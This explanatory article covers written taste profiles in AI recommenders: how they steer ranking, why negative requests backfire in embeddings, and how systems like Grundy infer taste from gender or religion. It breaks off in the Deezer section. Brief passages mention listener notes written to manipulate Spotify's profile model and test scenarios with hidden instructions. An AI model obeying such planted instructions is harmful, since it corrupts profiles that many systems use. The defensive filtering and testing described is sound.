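# Written taste profiles in AI recommenders and generators, and the risk of stereotyped taste inference

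## What a written taste profile is and how it steers a system

A written taste profile is a short text in ordinary language that describes one person's preferences. A recommender (a program that picks items from a catalogue, such as the films on a streaming service) or a generator (a program that produces new text, images or music) reads the profile and decides from it what to show or make. An invented profile for films might run:

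*Likes heist films and slow science fiction. Prefers night scenes lit by neon. Favourite directors: Michael Mann and Wong Kar-wai.*

These twenty words cover two genres, one visual style and two directors. Most recommenders instead describe a person with a behavioural embedding, a list of numbers that the system computes from what the person played, watched or bought and uses to predict what they will choose next. The embedding usually predicts better than a written profile, but the person cannot read it, and no single number in it stands for heist films.

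### Who writes the profile

Sometimes the person writes the profile. More often a language model writes it from a record of what the person has watched, rated or reviewed. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), an overview of the field, covers both practices. A chat assistant that keeps notes from past conversations also ends up with a profile. If someone mentions *Heat* on Monday and asks about *Chungking Express* on Thursday, the notes may end up close to the twenty words above, although the person never wrote them.

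A language model can write a more specific taste profile if the person's history is first grouped by topic. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a profile writer built for a video platform with billions of users. The system groups a person's recent videos by topic, samples a few titles from each group, and has a small language model label each group. The model produced the label "bengali tv shows" when it was given one viewer's titles as a plain chronological list, but it named individual series when the titles were grouped. For the invented film fan, that is roughly the difference between "crime films" and "heist films".

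A record of viewing also contains things the person did not care for. When Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of American users, over 80% said a label summarised the videos behind it very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. Users complained of missing or outdated interests, repetitive labels and interests the model had inferred from sporadic viewing. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Meta for Instagram and Facebook, where 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests and found about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 29% had passed and 41% came from content they had viewed without any personal interest. Someone who sat through several war films with a flatmate can easily be given "war films" as an interest. Checks of single labels also don't show whether people recognise themselves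 in a whole profile, which the music service Deezer has tested with its listeners.

### Three ways a profile acts

The simplest method is to put the profile in a prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers. The service pastes the twenty words above a request for ten films, and the model continues with titles. It relies on associations in its training text, where "heist", "neon" and "Michael Mann" tend to occur near *Thief* (1981), so *Thief* becomes a likely continuation. The model doesn't consult a catalogue, and Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024) note in *TEARS* that models therefore invent some titles and cover only part of the catalogue. Services usually address this by giving the model a list of real films to score against the profile, then sorting the films by score. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, a survey by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026),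 calls a model that names titles a generator and a model that reorders a given list a re-ranker.

Matching works without any conversation. A text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, processes the profile and the description of every film in the catalogue. The service then computes how closely the profile's list *p* points in the same direction as each film's list *d*, usually with the cosine formula

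cos(*p*, *d*) = (*p* · *d*) / (|*p*| |*d*|),

and shows the films with the highest values. This is fast, because the service can process the film descriptions in advance. It also depends entirely on what the descriptions contain. A synopsis of *Thief* will mention a safecracker, which suits "heist films". It will probably not mention neon, so the line about visual style has little to match.

The third route combines the text with a behavioural embedding inside a ranker, the component that puts candidate items in their final order. In TEARS one encoder turns the written profile into a list of numbers *z*ₛ, and another turns the person's past ratings into a list *z*ᵣ. Training pulls the two lists towards each other so that they share one space, and the system mixes them:

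*z* = α*z*ₛ + (1 − α)*z*ᵣ

A decoder converts *z* into a score for every film. Deleting "heist films" from the profile changes the list at once when α = 1, because only the text counts, and has no effect when α = 0. Penaloza and colleagues trained the system at α = 0.5, and a user or operator can change α afterwards.

Large services combine text and behaviour in other ways. Wang and colleagues let a behavioural model choose videos, but only from those that match a written interest. In a live test of more than 30 days, this raised watch time by 0.04% and active users by 0.03%, which are small shares of a very large total. Meta adds videos that match a written interest to the pool of candidates, raises their scores, and can reserve a few of the top positions for them.

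Steering means changing a system's output by changing the profile or adding a request to it. How well it works depends heavily on how the system uses the profile. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to film profiles, asking for more or less of either a genre or a kind of sensitive content, such as a dog's death. They ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after the edit. Their measure is 1 when all the fitting films are at the top, 0 when they are all at the bottom and 0.5 for a random order. Requests for more raised the measure by 0.048 when a language model scored the films and by 0.064 when an encoder matched them to the profile. Requests for less lowered it by 0.027 with the language model, but raised it by 0.047 with the encoder, which is the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, liked or disliked,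 draws the embedding towards films about it. Adding "no war films" to the invented profile may well make a matching system recommend more of them.

Even the successful shifts are small, in large part because the language model has incomplete information about films. When the researchers added to each film's description whether the topic applied, its shifts grew to 0.130 up and 0.168 down.

The effect of a written profile also depends on the parts of the system that act on it. On the day that Instagram users declared new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Guo and colleagues switched off the parts that act on declarations, one after another, for randomly chosen users. Same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points, of which 13.7 came from the step that fetches matching candidates, 11.1 from the reserved top positions and 8.7 from the higher scores. A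 substantial share of the interests still received a match with all of these parts switched off, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows such videos anyway. Some of the matches that users attribute to an edit would therefore have appeared without it.

### What text gains and what it loses

The film fan can read the invented profile in ten seconds, decide that "slow science fiction" reflects one sleepless month, and delete that phrase. To correct a behavioural embedding, they would have to watch other things until it changed. A written profile also works for new users, who have no history from which to compute an embedding but can type twenty words. A service can also preserve users' corrections. Meta stores users' own additions and removals separately from the inferred interests so that later inference does not undo them.

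The modern form of the idea dates from *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), in which Radlinski, Balog and colleagues proposed that a recommender should work only from a short written summary that the user could read and rewrite. In their illustration, a program condenses nine film ratings into a few sentences. After the user rewrites them, the suggestions change from *Mission to Mars* and *The Green Mile* to *Arrival* and *No Country for Old Men*. Working systems followed in 2024. In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, Dai, Zhou and Joachims had one language model write a profile from a person's film ratings and another use it to make predictions. For users with little history, this rivalled matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a list of numbers for each user and each film from everybody's ratings. In *Transparent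 and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues generated profiles of at most 200 tokens (word pieces) from people's reviews. On Amazon film and television reviews, their typical error was 0.94 stars, against 0.93 for matrix factorisation, and simulated edits that added a liking brought more matching items into the top ten. The profiles sometimes included actors and characters that the reviews had not mentioned, which can introduce false details. In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024), training the profile writer for the recommendation task brought it level with conventional recommenders while keeping the profiles readable.

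Penaloza and colleagues found that text summaries generally lose some of the information in the numerical representation, and that recommending from the summary alone is substantially less accurate. Their mixture of the two beat three standard models. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in Spotify's production system, where text alone did worse than the behavioural embedding and the combination did best. One reason is that an embedding learns from other people. If thousands of viewers who loved *Thief* also loved some obscure Korean thriller, the embedding captures that link, but the twenty-word profile does not. When Dai and colleagues gave matrix factorisation more ratings from other users, it improved greatly, while their text method could not use the extra data.

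Written profiles are also limited by how people describe their own taste. Radlinski and colleagues cite transcripts in which people described their taste in films loosely and rarely mentioned actors or directors, so a profile the film fan wrote unaided might well lack both Mann and Wong. They also warn that what people say they prefer may differ from what they select. Data from Instagram hint at such a gap. Among users who had declared an interest, videos matching a declared interest drew more likes than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but people skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The two sets of videos also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only descriptive.

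### How researchers score a ranking

To compare such systems, researchers usually hide some of a person's later choices and check how high each system ranks them. Three measures recur.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@k | The share of the items a person really chose that appear in the top k | The person later watched five films, and two are in the top ten: Recall@10 = 2/5 = 0.4 |
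| MRR (mean reciprocal rank) | 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, averaged over people or requests | First correct items at positions 1, 2 and 4: (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58 |
| NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | Each correct item in the top k earns 1/log₂(position + 1); the measure divides the total by the best total that any order could reach | One correct film, at position 3: 1/log₂(4) = 0.5, against a best possible 1, so NDCG = 0.5 |

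A short profile can be mostly correct and still leave out most of what someone likes, so recall needs to be read alongside precision, the share of the top k that is correct. Guo and colleagues measured both for written interests instead of films, using lists that users had confirmed and completed. Of the first ten interests that Meta's specialised model wrote for a person, 81% were correct, but they covered only 29% of the interests on that person's list.

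All of these measures score a correct prediction the same way, however the system arrived at it. If a woman watches a recommended romance, a system that put it at the top of her list because she had watched twenty romances gets the same score as one that put it there because she is a woman.

### Grundy, a librarian program from 1979

Recommending from a description of a person and guessing their tastes from their group are both much older than language models. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. The *Preface* to a 1988 journal issue on user modelling gives Rich's work as one of two possible starting points for the field.

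Grundy asked for a user's name and a few single words of self-description, then interpreted them using stereotypes, which Rich defines as bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Each trait has a value, commonly between −5 and 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for example, gives taste for thrills a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and taste for romance a value of −5 with a rating of 500. A trigger links an event to a stereotype and has its own rating. If a user reports never watching television, a trigger activates NON-TV-PERSON at 800, which suggests an educated and serious reader. One stereotype can also activate another, as SCIENTIST does with EDUCATED-PERSON at 900.

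Grundy starts every new user with a stereotype named ANY-PERSON. It supplies default traits, mostly middling values, with ratings so low that any specific information immediately replaces them. When several stereotypes affect the same numerical trait, Grundy averages their values, weighted by rating, and records which stereotypes contributed.

In Rich's sample session, a user types the name John Greene. From "John" alone, Grundy activates the MAN stereotype and infers a fairly high tolerance for violence, a liking for fast plots and a negative interest in romance. He then describes himself as humorous, Jewish and eccentric, among other things. From "Jewish", the program infers liberal politics and an interest in religion, and it suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun, which he declines. Grundy goes through its reasons one by one, starting with the least certain, until he answers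 that the relationship of man to God does not interest him, and it drops that assumption. Based on "eccentric", it next suggests *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he has already read and liked.

Grundy also revised its stereotypes as people used it. Contrary evidence lowered a prediction's rating by the evidence's rating divided by the prediction's old rating, and confirming evidence raised it by the same amount. High ratings therefore changed more slowly than low ones. Contrary evidence rated 900 would lower a rating of 100 by nine points but a rating of 900 by only one. The predicted values could still change. The MAN stereotype at first predicted a liking for very fast and suspenseful books, but its values for speed and suspense fell considerably during the trial because the men who tried the program were mostly intellectuals who also enjoyed philosophical novels and literary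 classics.

Rich tested Grundy with 23 people. Users said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose using its model of them (72%), and 54 of the 114 it offered at random at the end of each conversation (47%). Better descriptions may explain part of the difference, because Grundy also picked at random which facts to mention about the random books. The test did not separate what Grundy gained from words that users had chosen, such as "humorous", from what it gained by inferring gender from a first name. Rich reported that Grundy inferred an interest in the conflict between art and science for ten users, and was right about nine. The tenth fitted three of the stereotypes that predicted the interest but definitely did not have it.

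### Default guess, group statistic, harmful stereotype

Rich published the model that Grundy built of a woman who had called herself a feminist and an intellectual. Its entry for suspense had a value of 0, a rating of 100, and the source ANY-PERSON. This is a default guess applied to everyone regardless of group, and the first real evidence removes it.

The model gave romance a value of 3 with a rating of 696. Its only source was the WOMAN stereotype, which a female first name had activated. This was stereotyped taste inference, which means guessing a person's preferences from a group they belong to, or seem to belong to, rather than from their own choices. The first name was an identity cue, meaning anything in the input that states or suggests a person's gender, age, race or other group membership. Rich acknowledged that the initial stereotypes, and therefore figures like 696, had almost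 no real data behind them.

Wühr, Lange and Schwarz (2017), in *Tears or Fears?*, asked one sample how much women or men like each of 17 film genres, and another sample how much they themselves liked each genre. People held gender stereotypes about 15 of the genres, and actual preferences differed between women and men for 11. Most of the stereotypes were right about which gender liked a genre more but wrong about the size of the difference, which they tended to exaggerate.

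Even an accurate statistic about a group reveals little about one person's taste. If 60% of women and 40% of men liked romantic films, a system that recommended romance to every woman and no man would still be wrong about four people in ten. Such a figure may be better than nothing as a weak starting point for a new user, provided that the user's first few choices can outweigh it. It becomes a harmful stereotype when a system applies it to an individual, often in exaggerated form, and lets it override that person's own choices. This happens if the film fan's account carries the name Maria and the service, guessing from her gender, adds "romantic comedies" to her profile and pushes heist films down her list despite her own record.

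Grundy had some protection against this, since it stored a confidence and a source for every belief and asked the user when a suggestion failed. A language model that writes "enjoys romantic comedies" into a profile records neither unless its designers require it. Meta's system has a partial equivalent, keeping an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's own history support it. This should remove interests that rest only on a guess about the user's group. Guo and colleagues measured the rule's effect against a reference profile. The share of kept interests that were correct rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that were kept fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

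Language models also pick up more cues than Grundy did. Ma and colleagues note that recommendations can vary with a person's gender, age or nationality even when nobody has stated it, because models infer such attributes from names, occupations, writing style and the course of a conversation. They add that lists that differ between groups are not necessarily unfair, since the groups may want different things. Distinguishing unfair differences from differences in taste requires knowing what people actually chose.

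## Spotify's written taste profiles

The music streaming service Spotify uses a language model to turn millions of listeners' past choices into a short text about each person's taste. Fazelnia and colleagues at Spotify described the system, called Textual User Taste, in September 2026 and compared it with the behavioural embeddings the company already used. Listeners see the text in the app as a feature called Taste Profile.

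Spotify's older use of "taste profile" refers to its interpretation of a person's taste, based on what they play and how. Its help page *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* uses the phrase this way. Spotify uses this interpretation for recommendations such as the Discover Weekly playlist and summaries such as Wrapped. The new feature gives listeners a written account of it and lets them reply.

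### From listening record to text

With a summary that the system writes once and stores, Spotify doesn't have to give its language models a person's full listening history each time. Histories are long, so this would be expensive, and many would exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

To write the summary, Spotify first totals a person's behaviour over several time spans, by artist, track, genre, podcast, audiobook and topic. It also includes whom the person follows, what they have hidden, how much they explore or repeat, and what they play at different times of the week. Titles, descriptions, categories and creators' names give the model some idea of what the items are. Listeners can add notes, such as "more jazz", which Spotify passes to the model separately so that it can tell stated preferences from inferred ones.

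The inputs that Fazelnia and colleagues list do not include the listener's own name, age or gender. Spotify's profile writer therefore appears to lack the kind of direct cue that Grundy used when it inferred from the name John that its user disliked romance. Any identity cue would have to come from the listening or the note.

The model returns four fields:

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
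|---|---|---|
| Music Taste | Lasting preferences, with representative artists or tracks | Mostly acoustic jazz, especially piano trios; some electronic music |
| Podcast Taste | Preferred topics and formats, and shows the person engages with | Long interviews about history |
| Audiobook Taste | Preferred genres and authors, and how the person listens | Crime novels, usually finished within a week |
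| Listening Rhythms | Patterns that recur over time and across kinds of content | News podcasts on weekday mornings, piano music late at night |

Because the fields are separate, a music search can use the first and ignore the rest. The format also reduces the need to invent preferences, since the model doesn't have to guess which novels someone would like if they have never opened an audiobook.

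Spotify writes the profiles with a fairly cheap language model trained to follow instructions. In the prompt, Spotify explains what each input means and sets the format and style. It asks the model to put recent evidence first while keeping lasting preferences. It also asks the model to avoid sensitive inferences and any names the data do not support.

Spotify went through seven versions of this prompt, using other language models as judges. The average score for factuality rose from 7.70 to 8.57 out of ten, and coherence from 6.46 to 7.98. The longest prompt produced the most factual and coherent profiles, but a shorter one produced the most specific. Longer prompts also cost more, which adds up when a service writes millions of profiles, so the team tried to shorten a prompt of about 6,800 tokens with a tool that removes the less informative words and keeps the format and safety instructions.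 Halving the prompt barely changed factuality (8.66 to 8.61). Cutting it to roughly a quarter lowered factuality to 7.80, and only 73.1% of the outputs had a valid format. At about a sixth of the original length, factuality fell to 3.31. A second method, which searches automatically for a good prompt, produced one of about 2,000 tokens that averaged 80.2% across the team's measures.

These scores are only a rough guide to whether a profile is right, since there is no correct profile to compare it with. Fazelnia and colleagues used seven judges, for factuality, coherence, coverage, specificity, diversity, relevance and safety. They warn that the judges may be biased and may score inconsistently across languages. In a statistical analysis of the seven scores, two main dimensions, the richness of the text and its factuality, together explained 93.7% of the variation, so a profile can be rich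 without being accurate.

### Checks before and after generation

Before generating a profile, Spotify filters out notes that are irrelevant, unsafe or written to manipulate the model. It then monitors the generated text for ordinary safety problems and for four risks specific to profiles: inference of protected attributes, personally identifiable information, emotional overreach, and unsupported claims about creators. Protected attributes are characteristics that discrimination law typically covers, such as sex, race or religion. For example, a profile that described someone as "a devout young mother" because they played lullabies and sermons would clearly be inferring protected attributes.

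Stereotyping is a risk even when the model isn't given a listener's age or gender, because listening reveals a lot about people. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers predicted age and gender from listening histories, and one that found information about people's habits and personality in thousands of public playlists. The Listening Rhythms field may be especially revealing, since regular listening times can reflect a job, a child's bedtime or a religious practice.

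A check on the finished text can catch an attribute that the text mentions more easily than one that influenced the text without appearing in it. For example, the model might take lullabies as a sign that the listener is a woman and add "soft romantic ballads" to the Music Taste field. The profile would then contain a stereotyped taste inference but no reference to gender. If the listener had never played any ballads, the factuality judge might catch this, provided that it compares each statement with the listening data. If the listener had played one or two, the statement would be technically supported and could pass both checks. Fazelnia and colleagues do not explain how either check treats such a case.

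They also wrote roughly 50 difficult scenarios in nine categories. These include listeners whose notes contradict their behaviour, accounts that several people share, empty profiles, notes in several languages, and notes with hidden instructions for the model. Shared accounts matter for taste inference because a parent's profile could easily fill up with a child's favourites. The paper contains no results for these scenarios, so it is unclear how often the system handled them well.

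### What happens to a listener's note

Spotify stores each finished profile and supplies the same text to the app and to other systems behind it. This saves money and keeps the systems consistent, but one wrong line can affect several of them. The model and prompt share a version number, so the team can evaluate a new combination before releasing it.

Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström presented the feature in March 2026 at SXSW, a technology and culture festival in Texas. Spotify's announcement, *A New Era of Personalization*, promised a beta for paying listeners in New Zealand "in the coming weeks". The rollout there was just beginning on 7 April, according to Mitchell's *Spotify tests Taste Profile for Premium users in NZ* (2026). On 23 September, Spotify extended the beta to paying listeners aged 18 and over in the United States, as Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell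 Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) reported. Taste Profile followed Prompted Playlist, a separate feature that builds a playlist from a written description and that, according to The Next Web (2026), reached the United States and Canada in late January.

Listeners can influence their Taste Profile by reading the summary and typing a request into a box labelled "Tell us more". Spotify filters the request and, if it passes, adds it to the inputs the next time the model writes the profile. Listeners can edit or delete their requests, but they cannot edit the stored profile. Some press coverage implied more direct control, as in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to let users edit the algorithm behind their personalized recommendations*.

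Under the proposal by Radlinski and colleagues, a user who disagreed with "crime novels, usually finished within a week" could delete the phrase. A Spotify listener has to write something like "I only played those for my mother", and the effect on the profile depends on how the model weighs that sentence against months of listening to crime novels. Spotify's design, however, makes it harder for unsafe or manipulative text to enter a profile that many systems use.

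Spotify's help page, *Taste Profile*, states that the feature cannot apply explicit rules such as "always show" or "never show". It also says an update may take a few minutes, while Hypebot reports that changes typically appear within a few hours. Listeners can also exclude a track or playlist, which reduces the effect of its past and future plays on recommendations. Exclusion would be the better tool for the mother's crime novels if it covered audiobooks, but the help page mentions only tracks and playlists.

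Notes are more useful for tastes that do not yet appear in the listening history. Hypebot gives the example of someone who has just discovered a genre and can ask for more of it before they have played much.

### Text compared with behavioural embeddings

To test how well a profile predicts future listening, Fazelnia and colleagues used 400,000 user-track pairs. They trained the same ranking model four times, using the behavioural embedding, the text profile, and two combinations of them to describe the user. They trained each model on 80% of the users and tested it on the other 20%. They converted the text into 120 numbers, the same length as the behavioural embedding, so that neither had an advantage in size.

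For the second comparison, the researchers trained a language model to rank search results with no information about the user, with either description alone, or with both. The test covered 10,000 search sessions and about 5.6 million pairs of a query and a candidate result, or roughly 560 pairs per session.

| Test | No user information | Text profile | Behavioural embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
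| Future tracks, MRR | not tested | 0.937 | 0.956 | 0.962 |
| Future tracks, NDCG@10 | not tested | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.941 |
| Search, gain in NDCG@7 | baseline | +0.9% | +1.7% | +2.2% |

Combining text and behaviour gives the best results in both tests, but the gains over behaviour alone are small, partly because the behavioural embedding leaves little room for improvement. With an MRR of 0.956, it nearly always ranks the right track first, and adding the text closes about a seventh of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Only about 30% of users got better predictions from the combination than from the behavioural embedding alone. When the researchers repeated the search test on a second time period, the gains from text alone and from behaviour alone were inconsistent, and only the combination helped in both periods.

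A third test checked whether a profile contains information specific to its user. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the user later played, using the user's own profile, a randomly chosen other user's profile, or no profile. MRR was 0.776 with the user's own profile, 0.656 with no profile and 0.477 with someone else's. Random ordering would give (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457.

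Even without a profile, the model did much better than chance, perhaps because it favoured well-known tracks. The wrong profile removed nearly all of that advantage, reducing performance by more (0.179) than the right profile improved it (0.120). This is a reason to worry about profiles that describe someone else's taste, including the taste of an imagined typical member of a group. A group-based guess would usually be closer to the truth than a random stranger's profile, so the damage should be smaller, but Fazelnia and colleagues did not test this.

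The test also does not show that the profile captures individual taste rather than group membership, because a random other user may differ in country, language and age. For a listener in São Paulo, a profile containing only "popular Brazilian music in Portuguese" would probably beat most strangers' profiles. A stricter test would take the other profile from someone of the same age, gender and country.

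Text and behaviour also group people differently. The researchers found each user's five nearest neighbours (the users with the most similar lists of numbers) by text and by behaviour, and only 17.5% of the neighbours were the same. Both descriptions start from the same listening data, and Fazelnia and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's own knowledge and the design of the prompt. That knowledge probably explains some of the improvement in the combined results. It may also include assumptions about what kind of person listens to what, so the useful extra information and the stereotypes could enter the profile in the same way.

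The last comparison tested stability by rewriting profiles after three and seven days, when about 95% of the inputs had not changed. The new versions had cosine similarities of 0.954 and 0.955 to the old ones. This is reassuring, because a language model can write different texts from the same data. However, the paper does not give the similarity between different listeners' profiles, which would make these figures easier to interpret. If any two profiles in this fixed format scored 0.9, then 0.954 would be much less impressive. The test also cannot show how quickly a profile follows a real change in taste.

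### Steering, and the trouble with "no electronic music"

For the steering tests, the researchers added a request to a profile, converted the longer text into numbers again, and looked at how the ranking of candidate tracks changed. Requests for more of a genre or mood worked for all eight they tried. On average, the number of top 20 tracks that fitted the request rose from about 11 (56%) to about 15 (74%). The starting figure is surprisingly high, and the paper does not explain how the team chose the candidate tracks, so the size of the rise may not carry over to Spotify's whole catalogue.

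Requests that described a situation, such as "music for falling asleep", moved the results further than genres and moods did, with an average shift in similarity of 0.069. Sequences of increasingly specific requests also worked. These findings come from a controlled experiment with an embedding-based recommender, and nobody asked listeners whether they liked the results.

The team also compared two ways of applying a request. Adding it to the end of the existing profile moved the results by 0.031, while having a language model regenerate the profile moved them by only 0.022. Spotify's live product regenerates the profile, the method with the smaller effect. On SteerEval, the film benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found the reverse when a language model scored the films. Having a model rewrite the profile produced larger shifts (0.059 up and 0.038 down) than adding a sentence (0.048 and 0.027).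 They suggest that rewriting removes older statements that conflict with the request. The difference may come from the type of model that processes the profile, since a language model can detect a contradiction, while an encoder blends all the statements together. Spotify uses its profiles with both kinds of system, so neither method is likely to be best for both.

Requests for less of something failed. When the researchers added "no electronic music", the results moved towards electronic music. Zhou and colleagues saw the same reversal with films, so the problem is probably not specific to Spotify's encoder.

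As with the films, naming the topic counts for more than rejecting it, probably because texts that reject a genre and texts that praise it use mostly the same words. A simplified example with only two numbers, one for jazz and one for electronic music, shows the effect. Suppose the jazz listener's profile becomes (0.9, 0.1). After the note "no electronic music", the second number rises because the text now mentions the genre again, and the profile becomes (0.9, 0.4). The cosine formula then gives these scores:

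| Track | Its numbers | Before the note | After the note | After the note, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic jazz | (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Jazz with electronic beats | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Electronic dance track | (0, 1) | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

After the note, the jazz track with electronic beats moves above acoustic jazz into first place, the opposite of what the listener asked for.

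The last column shows a possible fix, which Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, proposed for document search. A language model first picks out the unwanted part of the request, here "electronic music". The system then scores every item against that part separately and subtracts the result:

score(*d*) = s(*d*, *q*) − β s(*d*, *t*)

Here *d* is the item, *q* the full text, *t* the unwanted part and *s* the similarity. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and the table uses 0.3. The original method also rescales the similarities before subtracting, but the example omits this step.

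Kim and colleagues tested this on 3,452 search requests that exclude something, using a collection of 90,406 documents. Without the penalty, the unwanted document appeared in the top five for 73% to 89% of requests, depending on the encoder. A weight of 0.3 lowered the average rate by 30 to 33 percentage points, while the share of requests for which the system found the right document fell by less than one point. A weight of 1 lowered the rate of unwanted documents to 3% to 4%, but the system found the right document for only 78% to 84% of requests, down from about 94%.

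The invented tracks suggest a similar trade-off in music. A penalty weight of 0.3 only cancels the note's unwanted effect, returning the dance track to 0.11, where it started. A listener who wanted less electronic music than before would need a larger weight, which would also push the jazz track with electronic beats further down, even if the listener loves it. Kim and colleagues had this problem with documents, where the method sometimes pushed down correct answers that mentioned the excluded subject only in passing.

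Another fix is to train the recommender on dislikes. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender whose profiles a language model wrote from descriptions of trailers. They trained one version on profiles that listed only likes, and another on profiles that also listed dislikes, based on ratings of two stars or lower. When they changed statements such as "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", only the version trained on dislikes consistently showed fewer films of that genre. Spotify would have some data for such training, because listeners hide tracks.

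In the version trained only on likes, removing every reference to a genre from the profile did lower that genre's share of the recommendations. This matters because Spotify's system regenerates the profile from the note and the listening data. If the new text leaves out electronic music, it has no mention of the genre for the encoder to pick up, but the failure could return if the text says "prefers to avoid electronic music". Fazelnia and colleagues demonstrated the failure by adding the request directly to the text, and they do not report which wording the production model tends to write, so it is uncertain how often listeners run into the problem.

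A third option is a model that processes the profile and the item together. A cross-encoder does this for one pair of texts at a time, and a language model can do it for a whole list. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested many kinds of search model on two sets of requests with negation. Only cross-encoders and language models that reorder a list did reasonably well on both, and even the best of them did worse than people. Further training on one set did not reliably help on the other, so a recommender that has learned "dislikes horror" may still mishandle "anything except horror". These models are also slower, so a service would normally use them only on a short list that a faster system has chosen.

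The simplest remedy is to have a model extract "electronic" from the note and filter out every track with that label. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that negative requests need explicit reasoning or filtering of this kind. But a filter works only as well as the labels, and someone who writes "less electronic music" probably doesn't want to lose all of it. According to Spotify's help page, Taste Profile doesn't currently support "never show" instructions, so listeners can't use it to set a strict exclusion.

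### What the paper leaves out

Spotify monitors profiles for inferences about protected attributes, but Fazelnia and colleagues do not report how many profiles the check flagged or how many it missed. This is the most important omission for stereotyped taste inference, because in a system of this size, one flagged profile in a million would mean something very different from one in a hundred. Estimating the misses would require reading a sample of profiles that had passed the check.

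The paper also contains no results by user group. The 30% of users who got better predictions could be spread evenly across groups, or they could mostly be people who listen to music well represented in the language model's training data. Figures by age, gender, country and language would be useful, particularly since the researchers suspect that their judges score languages inconsistently. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), from the music service Deezer, looks for uneven quality in written profiles.

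A measure of exposure, meaning which items a person is shown and how varied they are, is also missing. The steering test counted how many of the top 20 tracks fitted a request, so 20 songs by one jazz trio would get a perfect score for "more jazz". The same stored profile can influence several parts of the app at once, so any loss of variety could add up. Personalised recommendations accounted for 35% of discoveries on Spotify in 2024, according to a company figure that Hypebot cites. Spotify has the means to study exposure, since it measured the variety of people's listening in an earlier experiment with podcast recommendations. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a rate of protected-attribute inference, results by user group or a measure of exposure for its written profiles.

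## Deezer's test of whether listeners recognise their profiles

In April 2025, 64 Deezer employees read profiles that language models had written from their listening, mixed with profiles of other people, and rated how well each one matched their own taste. Bruno Sguerra and three colleagues report the results in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*. They also tested whether the profiles that people recognise are the ones that lead to good recommendations. Spotify, by contrast, tested its written profiles with prediction tasks and with language models as judges. Fazelnia and colleagues used a model even to compare a user's own profile with a stranger's.

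### How the researchers made the profiles

Sguerra and colleagues took a year of each participant's listening and ignored plays of 30 seconds or less. They chose the most played artists and then those artists' most played tracks, so that someone who had one album on repeat would not get a profile of just that album. This gave 15 tracks per person. They did this separately for the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, because a short window shows current interests and a long one shows steadier habits.

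The models received each track's title, play count, artist, album, year, country of origin and genres. As at Spotify, the inputs did not include the listener's age or gender. The models were prompted to write one short, readable paragraph that did not focus on track and artist names. Three models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote one profile for each of the four windows, making 12 per person.

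The paper's appendix lists 15 tracks, with 98 plays in total, from one participant's 90 days of listening. The most played track, with 19 plays, was by the British electronic act Franc Moody. Six tracks were by Latin American or Spanish artists, including Bad Bunny and Shakira, and together accounted for 44 plays. A few tracks were for sleep and relaxation, such as "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)".

| Model | What its profile emphasised | Rating out of 7 |
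|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Electronic music first, then pop with some Latin influence, then rap and rock | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Electronic music and, as a separate major interest, several kinds of Latin music; also music for relaxing | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 | A blend of electronic and pop with Latin and Caribbean influences; names Bad Bunny, Shakira and Daddy Yankee | 4 |

The participant did not explain the ratings, but the texts suggest some reasons. DeepSeek treated Latin music, which made up almost half of the plays, as a kind of pop and left out the relaxation tracks. Llama covered both, but described an instrumental cover of a Calvin Harris dance track as calming and atmospheric. Gemini gave Latin music due weight and mentioned that some tracks served as background. All three models had the same input, so the three-point gap comes from what each one selected and how it phrased it.

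### Decoys and the recognition score

A rating of 4 or even 7 means little by itself, because people readily accept vague descriptions as being about them. The psychologist Bertram Forer described this in 1949, and it is now usually called the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the idea to AI and reports that fictitious positive predictions biased people's judgement of how valid and personal those predictions were. Taste profiles can have the same problem. Gemini's profile begins with the claim that the user enjoys "a diverse mix of music", which would describe most people with a streaming account.

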